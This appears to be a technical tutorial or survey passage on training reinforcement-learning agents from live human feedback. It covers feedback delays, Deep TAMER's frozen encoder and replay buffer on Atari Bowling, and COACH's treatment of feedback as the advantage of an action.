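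Much of this error averages out over many throws. The agent waits after good throws as well as bad ones, so the prediction for waiting drifts towards the trainer's average rating, while the prediction for a poor release keeps falling. Early in training, though, if the first few throws are bad, the prediction for waiting while the ball rolls becomes negative. An action that the trainer has never rated may then look better because its prediction is still near zero, and the agent will change behaviour that had nothing wrong with it.

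Averaging cannot help if a harmless action always accompanies a bad one. If the character always moves up just before a poor release, the movement explains the feedback as well as the release does, and neither loss can separate the two until the agent does one without the other. The windows also overlap. With one signal every 1.25 seconds, each time step falls into about three windows, so praise for one throw can be credited to actions that belong to the next. Overlapping credit can also lead an agent into loops.

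Recent work on a related problem suggests that blaming a whole window of actions can hurt learning. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies people who supervise a simulated car and take over when it makes a mistake. If the supervisor takes over only just before the car hits a tree, the car learns how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the road in the first place. An earlier method treats the moments just before a takeover as bad. When Zhu and colleagues extended this to all of the last 30 time steps, performance was poor, which suggests to them that the window contains both good and bad actions.

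Their own method learns a cost for each action and adds up the costs over the window. Training pushes the total for a stretch that ended in a takeover above the total for a comparable stretch that did not. As with TAMER's loss, the total doesn't show which action is to blame. Zhu and colleagues therefore added small random errors to the expert's actions and trained the model to predict the size of each error. Without this step, the average distance on a simulated highway fell from 970 to 381 units, and the share of drives that ended in a crash or another serious driving error rose from 28 to 99 per cent. A takeover provides more information than a rating given by key press, because it includes the supervisor's own driving. But the result shows that a model trained only on totals over a window can fail badly, as the example with A, B and C suggests.

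### When a constant shift is enough

The simplest alternative is to assume that the trainer always responds after the same delay and to assign the whole signal to the action taken that long before it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) includes a version of TAMER that pairs each signal with the features from two time steps earlier. A constant shift has only one parameter, the delay, and does not spread credit over neighbouring actions.

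A constant shift is accurate enough if the delay varies little compared with the length of an action. Even a three-second delay would be no problem if it never varied. Nexi, the robot that Knox, Stone and Breazeal trained, is a favourable case. It moved forward or stood still for 1.5 seconds at a time and turned for 2.5 seconds, and they assumed that delays were uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. A constant shift of 0.5 seconds would usually have found the same action.

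The table gives estimates of how often a constant shift would match feedback to the wrong action in three tasks. The estimates are based on a shift equal to the midpoint of the delay range, delays spread evenly over that range, and a trainer who is equally likely to react to any moment of an action.

| Task | Length of an action | Range of delays | Signals given to the wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
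| Nexi, turning | 2.5 s | 0.2 to 0.8 s | 6% |
| Nexi, moving forward or standing still | 1.5 s | 0.2 to 0.8 s | 10% |
| Mountain Car | 0.15 s | 0.2 to 0.6 s | 63% |
| Bowling | 0.05 s | 0.2 to 4 s | 99% |

The last two figures may be less serious than they look. If the Bowling character moves up for 20 steps in a row, it makes little difference whether the agent attaches a rating to the twelfth step or the fifteenth. A constant shift can therefore work with very short actions as long as the agent's behaviour changes slowly. GUIDE, a later method with denser feedback, uses shifts of 1 and 2 seconds. The release of the ball is harder to match because it lasts only one step. With delays of 2 to 4 seconds, a constant shift of 3 seconds could miss it by up to 20 steps, so a window is the better choice.

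A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by making the actions longer. In Knox and Stone's experience, trainers can rate individual actions if there are several seconds between them, but not if there are several actions per second. They did not study where the limit lies. They also warn that slowing a task down may change its character and may be impossible with a physical machine such as a helicopter.

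### Measuring a trainer's delay before training

Asking trainers how quickly they respond makes little sense. Huang, Aronson and Short (2024), in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, had people rate a robot arm that was trying to lower a plastic cup over a small ball-shaped robot. Afterwards, the participants adjusted a simulated trainer until it seemed to respond as they had. Seven of the 22 participants in the analysis set its delay to practically zero, although none of the 22 had responded without delay. Across the group, reported delays had no significant correlation with measured delays (ρ = −0.15, p = 0.49).

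A better approach is to show the trainer recorded play before training starts. For Bowling, the designer could prepare about 30 throws, note when the ball leaves the character's hand in each, and have the trainer rate them at normal speed with the usual keys. The designer can then measure the delay from each release to the key press that follows, and use a histogram of the delays to choose a distribution. If nearly all the delays fall between 2 and 4 seconds, a uniform distribution over that range covers 40 time steps with a weight of 0.025 each, almost twice the weight the release had before. The recordings should also include obvious mistakes in positioning the character, because a trainer may respond to those at once. The histogram might then have two peaks, and a narrow window around one of them would miss the other kind of feedback.

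Actions need to be far enough apart for late feedback to be matched to the right one. Huang and colleagues measured each delay from the start of the latest action, and most of the arm's actions lasted 1.2 seconds. If someone responded 1.5 seconds after one of these actions began, they would therefore have recorded a response to the next action with a delay of 0.3 seconds. They acknowledge that feedback may not always refer to the latest action, but report that most responses came before the action ended.

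With a physical robot, the designer should measure feedback delay from when the trainer can see the movement. The robot Nexi needed time to accelerate whenever it changed actions, so the trainer could still be watching the old movement after the new action had begun. Knox, Stone and Breazeal made each action long enough for the trainer to see and rate it. They also had Nexi repeat its previous action when several actions had the same prediction, so that it changed direction less often. Knox was the only trainer, and a newcomer might have found the timing harder.

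One measurement of the delay may not be enough for a long session, because Zhu and colleagues expect supervisors to wait longer as they come to trust an agent and give it a chance to recover from small mistakes. Longer delays can slow learning, as they did when Huang and colleagues delayed the feedback of an otherwise perfect simulated trainer in a simple taxi game. Zhu and colleagues tested delay with a simulated human body controlled by a program, using equally large sets of takeovers. The agent's average reward was 4,165 when the takeovers came early, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 when they came late. Arakawa and colleagues used DQN-TAMER to test what happens when the assumed delay is wrong.

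In the method of Zhu and colleagues, the supervisor gives each takeover one of four labels, either after it happens or once all the data is in. The labels range from a minor mistake to a crash that has already happened. On the simulated highway, the agent travelled 928 units on average with these labels and 706 when Zhu and colleagues replaced them with the level of tolerance they had asked the supervisor to aim for. People may find it easier to judge how serious a situation had become than to estimate their own delay in seconds, which would explain why the labels helped even though the participants in Huang and colleagues' study misjudged their delays. But labelling is extra work for the supervisor. Ideally, the agent would learn the delay from the feedback itself, but Zhu and colleagues leave automatic estimation to future work.

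## Training a deep reward network on about a thousand signals

After the agent has weighted the delays, each key press in Bowling yields about 76 training examples, one for every action in the window, all with the same rating. A 15-minute session provides some 700 to 1,000 of these sets. To learn from so little, Warnell and colleagues divided Deep TAMER's reward model into two neural networks. The encoder, *f*, compresses the two screen images into 100 numbers. A much smaller network, the head, *z*, turns those numbers into one predicted rating per action:

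Ĥ(s, a) = z(f(s), a)

The encoder learns from recorded play before the trainer arrives and does not change after that. The trainer's feedback adjusts only the head.

### Learning to compress the screen

The encoder is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. Each filter uses the same weights at every position, so the encoder has only 76,035 parameters (adjustable numbers) for an input of 51,200 pixel values. A single layer connecting every pixel value to each of the 100 outputs would need 5.12 million parameters.

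No ratings are necessary at this stage. A program plays Bowling in a simulator by choosing actions at random, and it saves the screens. Another network, the decoder, has the encoder's structure in reverse and tries to rebuild each state from the 100 numbers. Encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder. With *g* for the decoder and *M* saved states, training minimises the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones:

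(1/M) Σ ‖ sᵢ − g(f(sᵢ)) ‖²

All information about the screen has to pass through the 100 numbers, so the encoder has to learn a short description of the screen. Warnell and colleagues then discard the decoder and freeze the encoder, keeping its parameters fixed.

The head has two layers of 16 units each and one output for each of Bowling's four actions. Every unit has one weight per input and a constant, so the first layer has 100 × 16 + 16 = 1,616 parameters, the second has 16 × 16 + 16 = 272 and the outputs have 16 × 4 + 4 = 68, for a total of 1,956. A rating for "bowl" corrects the network only through the "bowl" output, but the correction also changes the two shared layers, which slightly shifts the predictions for the other actions.

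These layers can represent the case that no linear model could, where releasing the ball is good only if its position matches that of the pins. Suppose one of the 100 numbers, *b*, is 1 when the ball is high and 0 when it is low, and another, *p*, does the same for the pins. A common type of unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such units are enough:

Ĥ = 1 − 2 max(0, b − p) − 2 max(0, p − b)

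The prediction is +1 if the positions match and −1 if they don't. A real encoder's outputs will not be this tidy, so the head may need many more of its 32 units to make the same prediction.

### Why the encoder stays fixed

Freezing the encoder greatly reduces the number of parameters that live feedback has to determine. With 720 signals, the ratios are:

| What live feedback has to determine | Parameters | Parameters per signal |
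|---|---|---|
| Linear model on the pixels | 204,800 | 284 |
| Encoder and head together | 77,991 | 108 |
| Head alone | 1,956 | 2.7 |

Parameter counts are only a rough guide to how much data a network needs. Even the head has more parameters than there are feedback signals, so it could still memorise some of the signals. But random play requires only computer time, so the encoder can train on as many screens as the designer likes. The scarce feedback is then used only to train the head, which is the part of the model that depends on the trainer's opinion.

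Freezing the encoder also reduces computation during the session. Its output for a given screen never changes, so a program can compute the 100 numbers once and store them. Each correction then involves only the head, which helps when the agent acts every 50 milliseconds and runs on a consumer laptop, which Warnell and colleagues consider sufficient. If the agent credits a "bad" to the wrong action, the mistake can distort the head's predictions but not the encoder's description of the screen.

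*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) tested freezing, though with a reward model that learned from comparisons instead of live ratings. Freezing the features the model had learned beforehand consistently made it more accurate, particularly when it had few comparisons to learn from. But for a competing method that had learned its features on several tasks at once, freezing made little difference when comparisons were few, so the benefit seems to depend on how good the frozen features are.

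### What the encoder can leave out

The autoencoder's training loss weights every pixel equally, so the ball in Bowling has little effect on it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the ball covers 16 of an image's 25,600 pixels, leaving out the ball adds at most 16 to the squared error. Drawing every pixel 0.03 too bright, a difference nobody would notice, adds about 23. Training can therefore reduce the error more by correcting a faint shade in the scenery than by drawing the ball.

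Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, measured how much such encoders keep. Atari games store facts like the position of the ball in 128 bytes of memory, so the true values are available for every screen. Anand and colleagues trained several encoders on frames from random play in 22 games and froze them. They then trained a linear classifier to predict each of these facts from the encoder's output. The scores below are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

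| Encoder | Bowling, all facts | Small objects, all games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Network that predicts the next frame's pixels | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| ST-DIM, the method of Anand and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Network trained on the true values | 0.95 | 0.66 |

On Bowling, the autoencoder was hardly better than an untrained network, and on small objects it was no better. Anand and colleagues give the same explanation as the example above, that a model trained to reproduce every pixel can miss the few that make up a small object with little increase in its error. ST-DIM trains the encoder without reproducing pixels. The encoder learns to recognise which frames, and which small patches of them, come from consecutive moments of play, and a moving ball helps the encoder do this.

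The 0.50 figure suggests that Deep TAMER's encoder may lose detail too, but it was measured on a different encoder. A variational autoencoder adds noise to its code during training, so it may lose more detail than a plain one. Deep TAMER's head is also nonlinear and may extract information that a linear classifier misses. However, Deep TAMER compresses the screen into 100 numbers, while Anand and colleagues allowed 256. Deep TAMER's results show that its encoder kept enough information for Bowling, but that may not include the ball, because an agent can choose where to release it based on the position of the character, which is larger.

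A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee useful features. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) describes two autoencoders that rebuilt photographs equally well, although a classifier could recognise objects far better from the features of one than from those of the other. A smaller version of the test Anand and colleagues used is safer. The designer can mark the ball in a few hundred saved frames and check whether a simple classifier can find it from the encoder's output. This can expose a poor encoder before any trainer spends time giving feedback.

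Random play may also miss the screens that matter later. The problem is mild in Bowling, where an agent that presses keys at random still knocks over some pins and reaches the end of the game. But it scores only about 23 points on average, so the encoder's training screens will rarely or never show a score of 150. The problem is much worse in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms. Random play there scores 0 according to the table in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025), and an encoder trained on it would represent little beyond the first room. The designer could retrain the encoder on screens from the partly trained agent, but this would change what the 100 numbers mean, and the head would have to be retrained on the stored feedback.

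### Using each signal many times

With the encoder frozen, the head still has 1,956 parameters to learn, and a single small correction per signal would not move them far. Deep TAMER therefore keeps every signal in a feedback replay buffer, together with all the actions it may refer to, and returns to it throughout the session. At each time step, the program does the following:

1. It passes the two latest images through the encoder and the head, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating.
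2. It records the state, the action, and the times at which the action began and ended.
3. If the trainer has just given a signal *h*, it finds every action whose delay weight is not zero. It adds the set to the buffer and immediately corrects the head once with this set alone.
4. At every tenth step, it draws several past signals at random from the buffer, with all the actions in their windows, and corrects the head once with these.

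Both kinds of correction use stochastic gradient descent on the weighted error. If *B* is the batch of actions and signals, and η is the step size, the head's parameters θ change by

θ ← θ − η ∇ [ (1/|B|) Σ w ( Ĥ(s, a) − h )² ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The immediate correction lets the trainer see some effect of each key press, and the corrections from the buffer do the bulk of the learning. As in TAMER, the agent never explores at random.

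During a session of 18,000 time steps, the head receives 1,800 corrections from the buffer, plus one for each new signal. With about 720 signals, the total is about 2,520 corrections, 3.5 times as many as without the buffer. With 1,000 signals, it is 2,800.

DQN also stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly, mainly to keep learning stable. Warnell and colleagues say they use their buffer to make up for sparse feedback instead. Reuse is also simpler here because a stored rating, unlike DQN's targets, does not change as the network learns.

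A fixed rating can become outdated, though, and the buffer replays early feedback more often than late feedback. If each buffer correction draws *m* signals and every stored signal is equally likely to be drawn, a signal that arrives *t* minutes into a 15-minute session will be drawn about 2.5*m* ln(15/*t*) times. That is 6.8*m* times for a signal from the end of the first minute, 1.0*m* for one from the tenth and 0.17*m* for one from the fourteenth. The early signals date from when the agent was at its worst and the trainer had seen least of it. If the trainer's standards rise during the session, the buffer keeps training the model on the old ones, whereas linear TAMER gives more weight to recent feedback. A designer could limit the buffer to the last few minutes or draw recent signals more often, but Warnell and colleagues did neither.

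Repeated training on the same few hundred signals can also lead a network to memorise them. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, guard against this in their model of human feedback by keeping one in five recorded trajectories out of training and stopping when the error on those no longer improves.

### Fifteen minutes of Bowling

Warnell and colleagues had nine trainers use Deep TAMER and nine use linear TAMER. Both groups had the same practice and 15 minutes of training. The comparison also included two ordinary deep reinforcement learning algorithms, Double DQN, a version of DQN that corrects its overestimation of action values, and A3C, which ran 16 copies of the game at once. The three other reference scores were the average of the trainers' own games, the score of a professional game tester, and the best previous result on Bowling, which came from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*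 (2017), a method that starts from recordings of human play.

The agents trained with Deep TAMER passed the trainers' average score after seven minutes. By the end of the 15 minutes, they also averaged a higher score than the professional tester and the method based on demonstrations. Linear TAMER, Double DQN and A3C learned no useful policy in the same time. According to Warnell and colleagues, Double DQN and A3C fail at Bowling even with their full training.

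The three Deep TAMER agents that did not outscore their trainers roughly matched them, which is an easy standard to meet because each trainer had played just two games. The comparison with the professional tester is more impressive. An individual agent's score rose and fell during training, so the final result depends partly on when the trainer stops. Warnell and colleagues attribute this fluctuation to the randomness of gradient descent. It is therefore worth saving copies of the network during training and testing them afterwards.

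### What made the difference

The comparison with linear TAMER is the measured evidence that a deep reward model can learn from images where a linear one fails. But the two methods differ in much more than depth:

| | Linear TAMER | Deep TAMER |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the part that learns from feedback | 51,200 pixel values | 100 numbers from the encoder |
| Data from before the session | none | screens from random play |
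| Parameters that feedback adjusts | 204,800 | 1,956 |
| Error | one for the whole window | one for each action |
| Use of each signal | once | many times |

Warnell and colleagues state that the linear agent used the same raw-pixel state space, with a separate set of weights for each action, and they attribute its failure to the linear model being insufficient for pixel input. That may be true, but the agent may instead have failed because 720 corrections were too few for 204,800 weights. All ten pins are standing at the start of each frame, so repeating one good throw would earn a respectable score. To repeat it, the agent has to rate "up", "down" and "bowl" correctly for each position of the character. A linear model could come close to this, because the character lights up different pixels in different positions.

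Another group of trainers could have tested how much the encoder contributed by training a linear model on its 100 outputs. Such a model needs only 404 parameters for the four actions, including constants. If it had performed nearly as well as Deep TAMER, that would suggest that most of Deep TAMER's performance came from the encoder. Warnell and colleagues did not run this test or similar ones that removed the buffer or trained the encoder and head together from the start. They chose the encoder's structure and other settings, except the delay distribution, by intuition, and they tested only one game.

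The Bowling experiment supports the method as a whole, but it doesn't show which parts to keep when the task changes. There are good arguments for freezing the encoder and keeping a buffer, but no Bowling result supports either choice individually. The 15 minutes also exclude the time for random play and for training the autoencoder. This matters little in a game, but a physical robot would have to collect images by moving at random, which is slow and could damage it, unless a simulator or existing video can supply similar ones.

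### Bowling scores since then

Deep reinforcement learning took some time to master Bowling. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) lists a score of 18 for Ape-X, a strong algorithm at the time, which is less than random play achieves. The paper's own agent, MuZero, reached 260 of 270 points, compared with 161 for a human player. *Agent57* (Badia et al., 2020) reports 251 for the agent of that name. These scores required a huge amount of play. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Agent57 was still at 34 points after a billion frames and reached 240 after 90 billion, which would take more than 47 years at the game's normal 60 frames per second. A successor, MEME, scored 262 after 200 million frames.

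More recent comparisons show how much still depends on the budget. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives scores after 10 million frames, or 46 hours of play. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* gives them after 200 million, or 39 days:

| Algorithm | After 10 million frames | After 200 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 29 | 30 |
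| Rainbow | 44 | 43 |
| PPO | 51 | – |
| MR.Q | 59 | – |
| BTR | – | 47 |
| DreamerV3 | 101 | 250 |
| MEME | – | 265 |

The two papers tested under different conditions, so small differences between the columns mean little. Some algorithms stay close to random play however long they train, while the best play almost perfectly. Even so, a trainer can greatly reduce how much an agent has to play. No algorithm in the first column reached the human score of 161 in 46 hours, which is 185 times as long as a Deep TAMER session. Warnell and colleagues show their scores only in a graph, but if their professional tester was about as good as the human player in these tables, their agents did better in 15 minutes than those algorithms did in 46 hours.

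Because its agent outscored the method that learned from recorded play, *Deep TAMER* concluded that rating has an advantage over demonstrating when a task is hard to perform but easy to judge. A year later, *Observe and Look Further* (2018) reported 178 points in Bowling for an agent that combined Ape-X with demonstrations, against 30 for Ape-X alone and 147 for an average human. This weakens that conclusion, since demonstrations can evidently take an agent beyond human level in Bowling too, if it is also allowed to practise for long enough.

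### Training the encoder during the session

Later systems for live feedback often omit the autoencoder. *CREW* (2024), a software platform by the same group as GUIDE, includes a version of Deep TAMER for continuous actions, such as a position on a scale. Its encoder is a three-layer convolutional network, apparently trained from scratch on the live feedback along with the rest of the model. To learn more from each image, the program shifts it by a random amount of up to 8 per cent. Fifty people trained agents with this version, compared with nine in the original experiment.

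In one task, the trainers gave five minutes of feedback on a modified game of Bowling. Agents trained by the 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests scored about 10 points more, out of a possible 100, than two ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. When Zhang and colleagues used the same game for GUIDE, with ten minutes of feedback, all methods performed similarly, including their version of Deep TAMER.

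This need not contradict Deep TAMER's large lead in the original experiment, because in the modified game the agent makes only one decision per throw. It chooses where to release the ball, how far to let it roll before it curves, and in which direction, and then receives the number of fallen pins as its reward. The ordinary algorithms therefore no longer have to work out which of dozens of actions earned the points. This fits the suspicion of Warnell and colleagues that rare and late points made Bowling hard. The scores are also noisy, since both studies tested each saved agent on only one game of ten throws.

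GUIDE shares one encoder between three networks: the one that chooses actions, the one that estimates their long-term value, and the one that predicts the trainer's feedback. The encoder can then learn from the environment reward as well as from the trainer. GUIDE's interface also collects a rating at every time step instead of one in 25. There is less reason to freeze the encoder with that much more data, but freezing still makes sense for sparse key presses. Neither study compared the two approaches directly.

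A reward model can also learn more from each judgement if the trainer gives a reason for it. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person compares two recorded clips of a robot's movement and marks why one is better. Like Deep TAMER's, the model has an encoder and a reward head, but it must also predict the marked reasons, so the encoder has to keep the information they refer to. In Bowling, a reason such as "released too high" would train the encoder to preserve the character's position. However, giving reasons takes time, which a trainer may not have while the game is running.

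### Borrowing an encoder

A designer can now also use an encoder pretrained on very large collections of images. Such an encoder doesn't depend on random play in the task, and it has learned to recognise a far wider range of objects than one game contains. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) found that these encoders retain enough detail for a compact network to predict precise rewards for robot tasks, even with a small dataset. Those rewards came from formulas, though, so they had none of the drift, hesitation or late key presses of human feedback.

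*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trains its reward model on people's comparisons of robot behaviour. The model builds on Qwen 3.5 VL, a four-billion-parameter model that processes images and text, and adds a single linear layer at the end to score each time step. As in Deep TAMER, the image encoder is frozen, but all the rest of the model is trained rather than only a small head. This is possible because training happens after the person has finished giving feedback. Training can run for up to 500 passes through the data, and the version that does best on held-out comparisons is kept. An agent that has to improve within minutes cannot do this.

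The image encoder can also come from a trained policy the robot already has. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) reuses the policy's encoder and derives rewards from the final images of successful demonstrations. The encoder needs no extra training and has already learned from the scenes in which the robot works. But the method requires successful demonstrations, because their final images serve as the goal.

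A ready-made encoder can fail in the same way as a custom one if it discards information the task needs. Atari graphics, for example, look very different from photographs. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* tested RISE, which adds a frozen, ready-made encoder and one that keeps learning to existing algorithms. The combination improved results across many tasks, but agents with only the frozen encoder did significantly worse than those with both. On Bowling, adding RISE lowered the BTR algorithm's score from 47 to 31. These agents learned from 200 million frames, enough to train an encoder of their own, so the result does not rule out using a frozen encoder with a thousand signals, but it suggests testing one on the task's images first.

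Several heads can share one encoder, whichever the designer chooses. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models, each on a different sample of the data, and averaged their predictions. Disagreement among the models shows where there is not yet enough feedback to determine the reward. On Deep TAMER's frozen encoder, five heads would have fewer than 10,000 parameters in total, and the agent could use their disagreement to detect situations the trainer has hardly rated. Agreement is less informative because all five heads receive the same 100 numbers. If the encoder fails to represent the ball, the heads may agree perfectly on a wrong prediction.

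## Treating feedback as a judgement of the current policy

Deep TAMER's reward model assumes that a rating depends only on the state and action, so the same throw from the same position should always get the same rating. But trainers may rate a throw relative to how well the agent has been playing. When a Bowling agent knocks over six pins after missing every pin until then, the trainer presses "good". Once six pins are normal, the trainer may stop pressing, and after the agent has managed nine, another six may get a "bad". No fixed function of state and action can fit all three responses to the same throw.

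The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls feedback policy-independent if it depends only on the quality of the action, and policy-dependent if it also depends on the agent's current policy. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, which suggests policy dependence. But MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that a tired trainer would also give less feedback. They therefore ran a user study to test whether people rate the same step differently depending on how the agent behaved before.

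### The same step after a good or a bad start

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided them. Participants saw examples of all three and read in the instructions which kind of dog they had.

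After every step, the participant rated the dog on a slider that ran from −50, for a mild electric shock, to +50, for praise and treats. Each dog made three attempts. On the third, every dog took the "alright" route, whatever the participant had done before. The groups differed only in what they had seen on the first two attempts. The table shows how they rated the first step of the third attempt:

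| First two attempts | Third attempt | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise. The first group's ratings differed significantly from those of both other groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since every participant had rated only two attempts by then, and a tired trainer would probably give less feedback rather than switch from praise to criticism.

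The study shows that the dog's history can change the sign of a rating. It is weaker evidence that people rate only improvement. If they did, an "alright" dog that stayed "alright" should have got about zero, not −18.3, and a dog that had got worse should have been rated lowest. Participants may have judged the dog against both its earlier behaviour and a fixed standard, the shortest route they had asked for. They may also have lost patience because the dog's behaviour was scripted and didn't respond to their criticism. Because the slider required a response after every step, the study can't show when a trainer with two keys would give no feedback.

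### How praise can undo what it rewards

Linear TAMER makes no correction when the trainer is silent, so it keeps a learned behaviour if praise stops, but it can lose the behaviour if praise becomes weaker. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first trained it to stay in front of the ball with many rapid presses, which TAMER added up to a large reward. Then they trained it to drive forward in front of the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward.

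Suppose the model predicts 5 for staying and 3 for driving. The trainer presses once to mean "still good", but that press gives staying a new target of 1, far below the prediction. If the resulting corrections move the prediction 60 per cent of the way to the target, it falls to 2.6, which is lower than the prediction for driving.

If the trainer has two keys and repeated presses aren't added up, all praise has the same strength, so this failure can't occur. But outdated praise can still keep a reward model's predictions too high. Suppose a trainer praises the six-pin throw ten times while it is an improvement and later criticises it four times. If all 14 signals count equally, the best prediction is (10 − 4)/14, or 0.43. An agent that always takes the highest-rated action will therefore keep making that throw instead of trying one whose prediction is still zero. The trainer would have to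 criticise the throw more than ten times in total to change this, and Deep TAMER's buffer makes the problem worse by replaying early signals more often than late ones.

### The advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage. The value of a state, *V*(*s*), is the return the agent can expect if it follows its current policy from there, which is the average of its action values weighted by how often it chooses each action:

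V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), summed over all actions a

The advantage is how much better a particular action is than this average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose a Bowling agent can make three throws, which knock over two, six and nine pins, and nothing else about the game depends on the choice. If it almost always makes one of them, *V* is practically the number of pins for that throw, and the advantages are:

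| The agent's usual throw | Two-pin throw | Six-pin throw | Nine-pin throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pins | 0 | +4 | +7 |
| Six pins | −4 | 0 | +3 |
| Nine pins | −7 | −3 | 0 |

Feedback for the same six-pin throw falls from +4 to 0 to −3. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback is also good teaching, and that animal trainers learn to give it. Praise fades as the learner adopts an action, which saves the trainer effort and removes the need for a separate training phase. Larger improvements earn more praise. A mediocre action earns praise while it is an improvement and criticism once the learner can do better, so the learner always has a direction in which to improve. MacGlashan and colleagues call this last strategy policy shaping, but it is unrelated to Griffith and colleagues' algorithm of the same name.

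Every row of the table ranks the three throws in the same order, so training a reward model on advantages would cause no problems if all the feedback referred to the same policy. Problems arise when the training data mixes ratings from different rows.

### Changing the policy directly

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, does not build a reward model. It uses each signal to change the policy itself. The method comes from policy gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy's parameters θ in the direction that increases the expected return, *J*. When the agent samples its actions from its policy, that direction is

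∇J = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) Q(s, a) ]

where E stands for the average over the states and actions the agent encounters. The term ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the change in θ that makes action *a* more likely, and *Q* determines how strongly to apply it. Subtracting *V*(*s*) from *Q* leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities in a state always add up to 1 and the terms ∇ log π therefore average to zero. The agent can thus use the advantage in place of *Q*, which makes the corrections less noisy.

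An actor-critic algorithm has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how good they were. In COACH the trainer is the critic, and the feedback signal *f* takes the place of the advantage:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

Suppose an agent has four actions, each with a preference of 0, and a softmax function turns these preferences into probabilities of 25 per cent each. The agent bowls and the trainer presses "good". With α = 1, the preference for bowling rises by 0.75 and the other three fall by 0.25 each, so the probability of bowling rises to 48 per cent. Pressing "bad" would have lowered it to 11 per cent, and pressing nothing would have left it at 25 per cent. Any praise, however weak, makes the action more likely, so the single press that sent the TurtleBot forward could not have done so here.

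With this update, though, an agent that is nearly certain to choose an action hardly responds to criticism of it, because the change in the chosen action's preference is proportional to 1 − π(*a* | *s*), the probability of not choosing it. If the agent bowls with a probability of 99 per cent, a "bad" lowers the preference by only 0.01 and the probability stays at about 99 per cent.

### Spreading a signal over earlier actions

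A signal often refers to more than one action. COACH handles this with an eligibility trace, a running total of recent policy changes that fades at a rate set by λ, a number between 0 and 1. At every time step the agent updates the trace, *e*, and any signal then scales the whole trace:

e ← λe + ∇ log π(a | s)

θ ← θ + α f e

Real-time COACH, the version for fast tasks, shifts each signal back by a constant delay, then uses the trace to spread it over even earlier actions. It can keep several traces with different values of λ, so the trainer can choose how far back a signal reaches.

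MacGlashan and colleagues tested this on the TurtleBot, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. They assumed that feedback lagged the action by six steps, or 0.2 seconds. The +1 and −1 buttons used λ = 0.95, so an action's weight halved about every 0.45 seconds. A third button gave +4 and used λ = 0.9999, so the weight took almost four minutes to halve. One of the researchers trained five behaviours. Each took less than two minutes, so pressing the +4 button rewarded nearly everything the robot had done up to then.

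The long trace let the trainer teach in a new way, by leading the robot through a behaviour. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder on its own. TAMER, given the same image features, learned the three simpler behaviours but failed to learn this one or to drive back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. It tended to forget earlier behaviours when it learned new ones.

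This comparison favours COACH in one respect, because the trainer deliberately gave fading praise and rated the size of each improvement, as COACH expects. The features were hand-made measurements of the two objects' colours, positions and sizes, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning from raw pixels. The robot also used a variant that adjusts the preferences directly instead of following the gradient of the policy. MacGlashan and colleagues chose this variant because it responds faster.

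### What the convergence claim assumes

The "convergent" in COACH's name refers to a proof that it follows the policy gradient to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. The proof assumes that the average feedback for an action equals *Q*(*s*, *a*), minus any amount that is the same for all actions in the state. The advantage meets this condition, but human feedback meets it only if several other assumptions hold.

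Treating feedback as the advantage of an action assumes that the trainer knows the agent's policy. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer can only estimate the policy by watching, and would have to look inside the agent to give exact advantages. The size of the signal also has to be right. An agent that usually knocks over two pins should get +4 for a six-pin throw and +7 for a nine-pin throw, but a trainer with one "good" key gives both the same feedback. If silence is equally likely after every action, it slows learning but does no other harm on average. If the trainer responds to most mistakes but few good throws, the average signal no longer matches the advantage.

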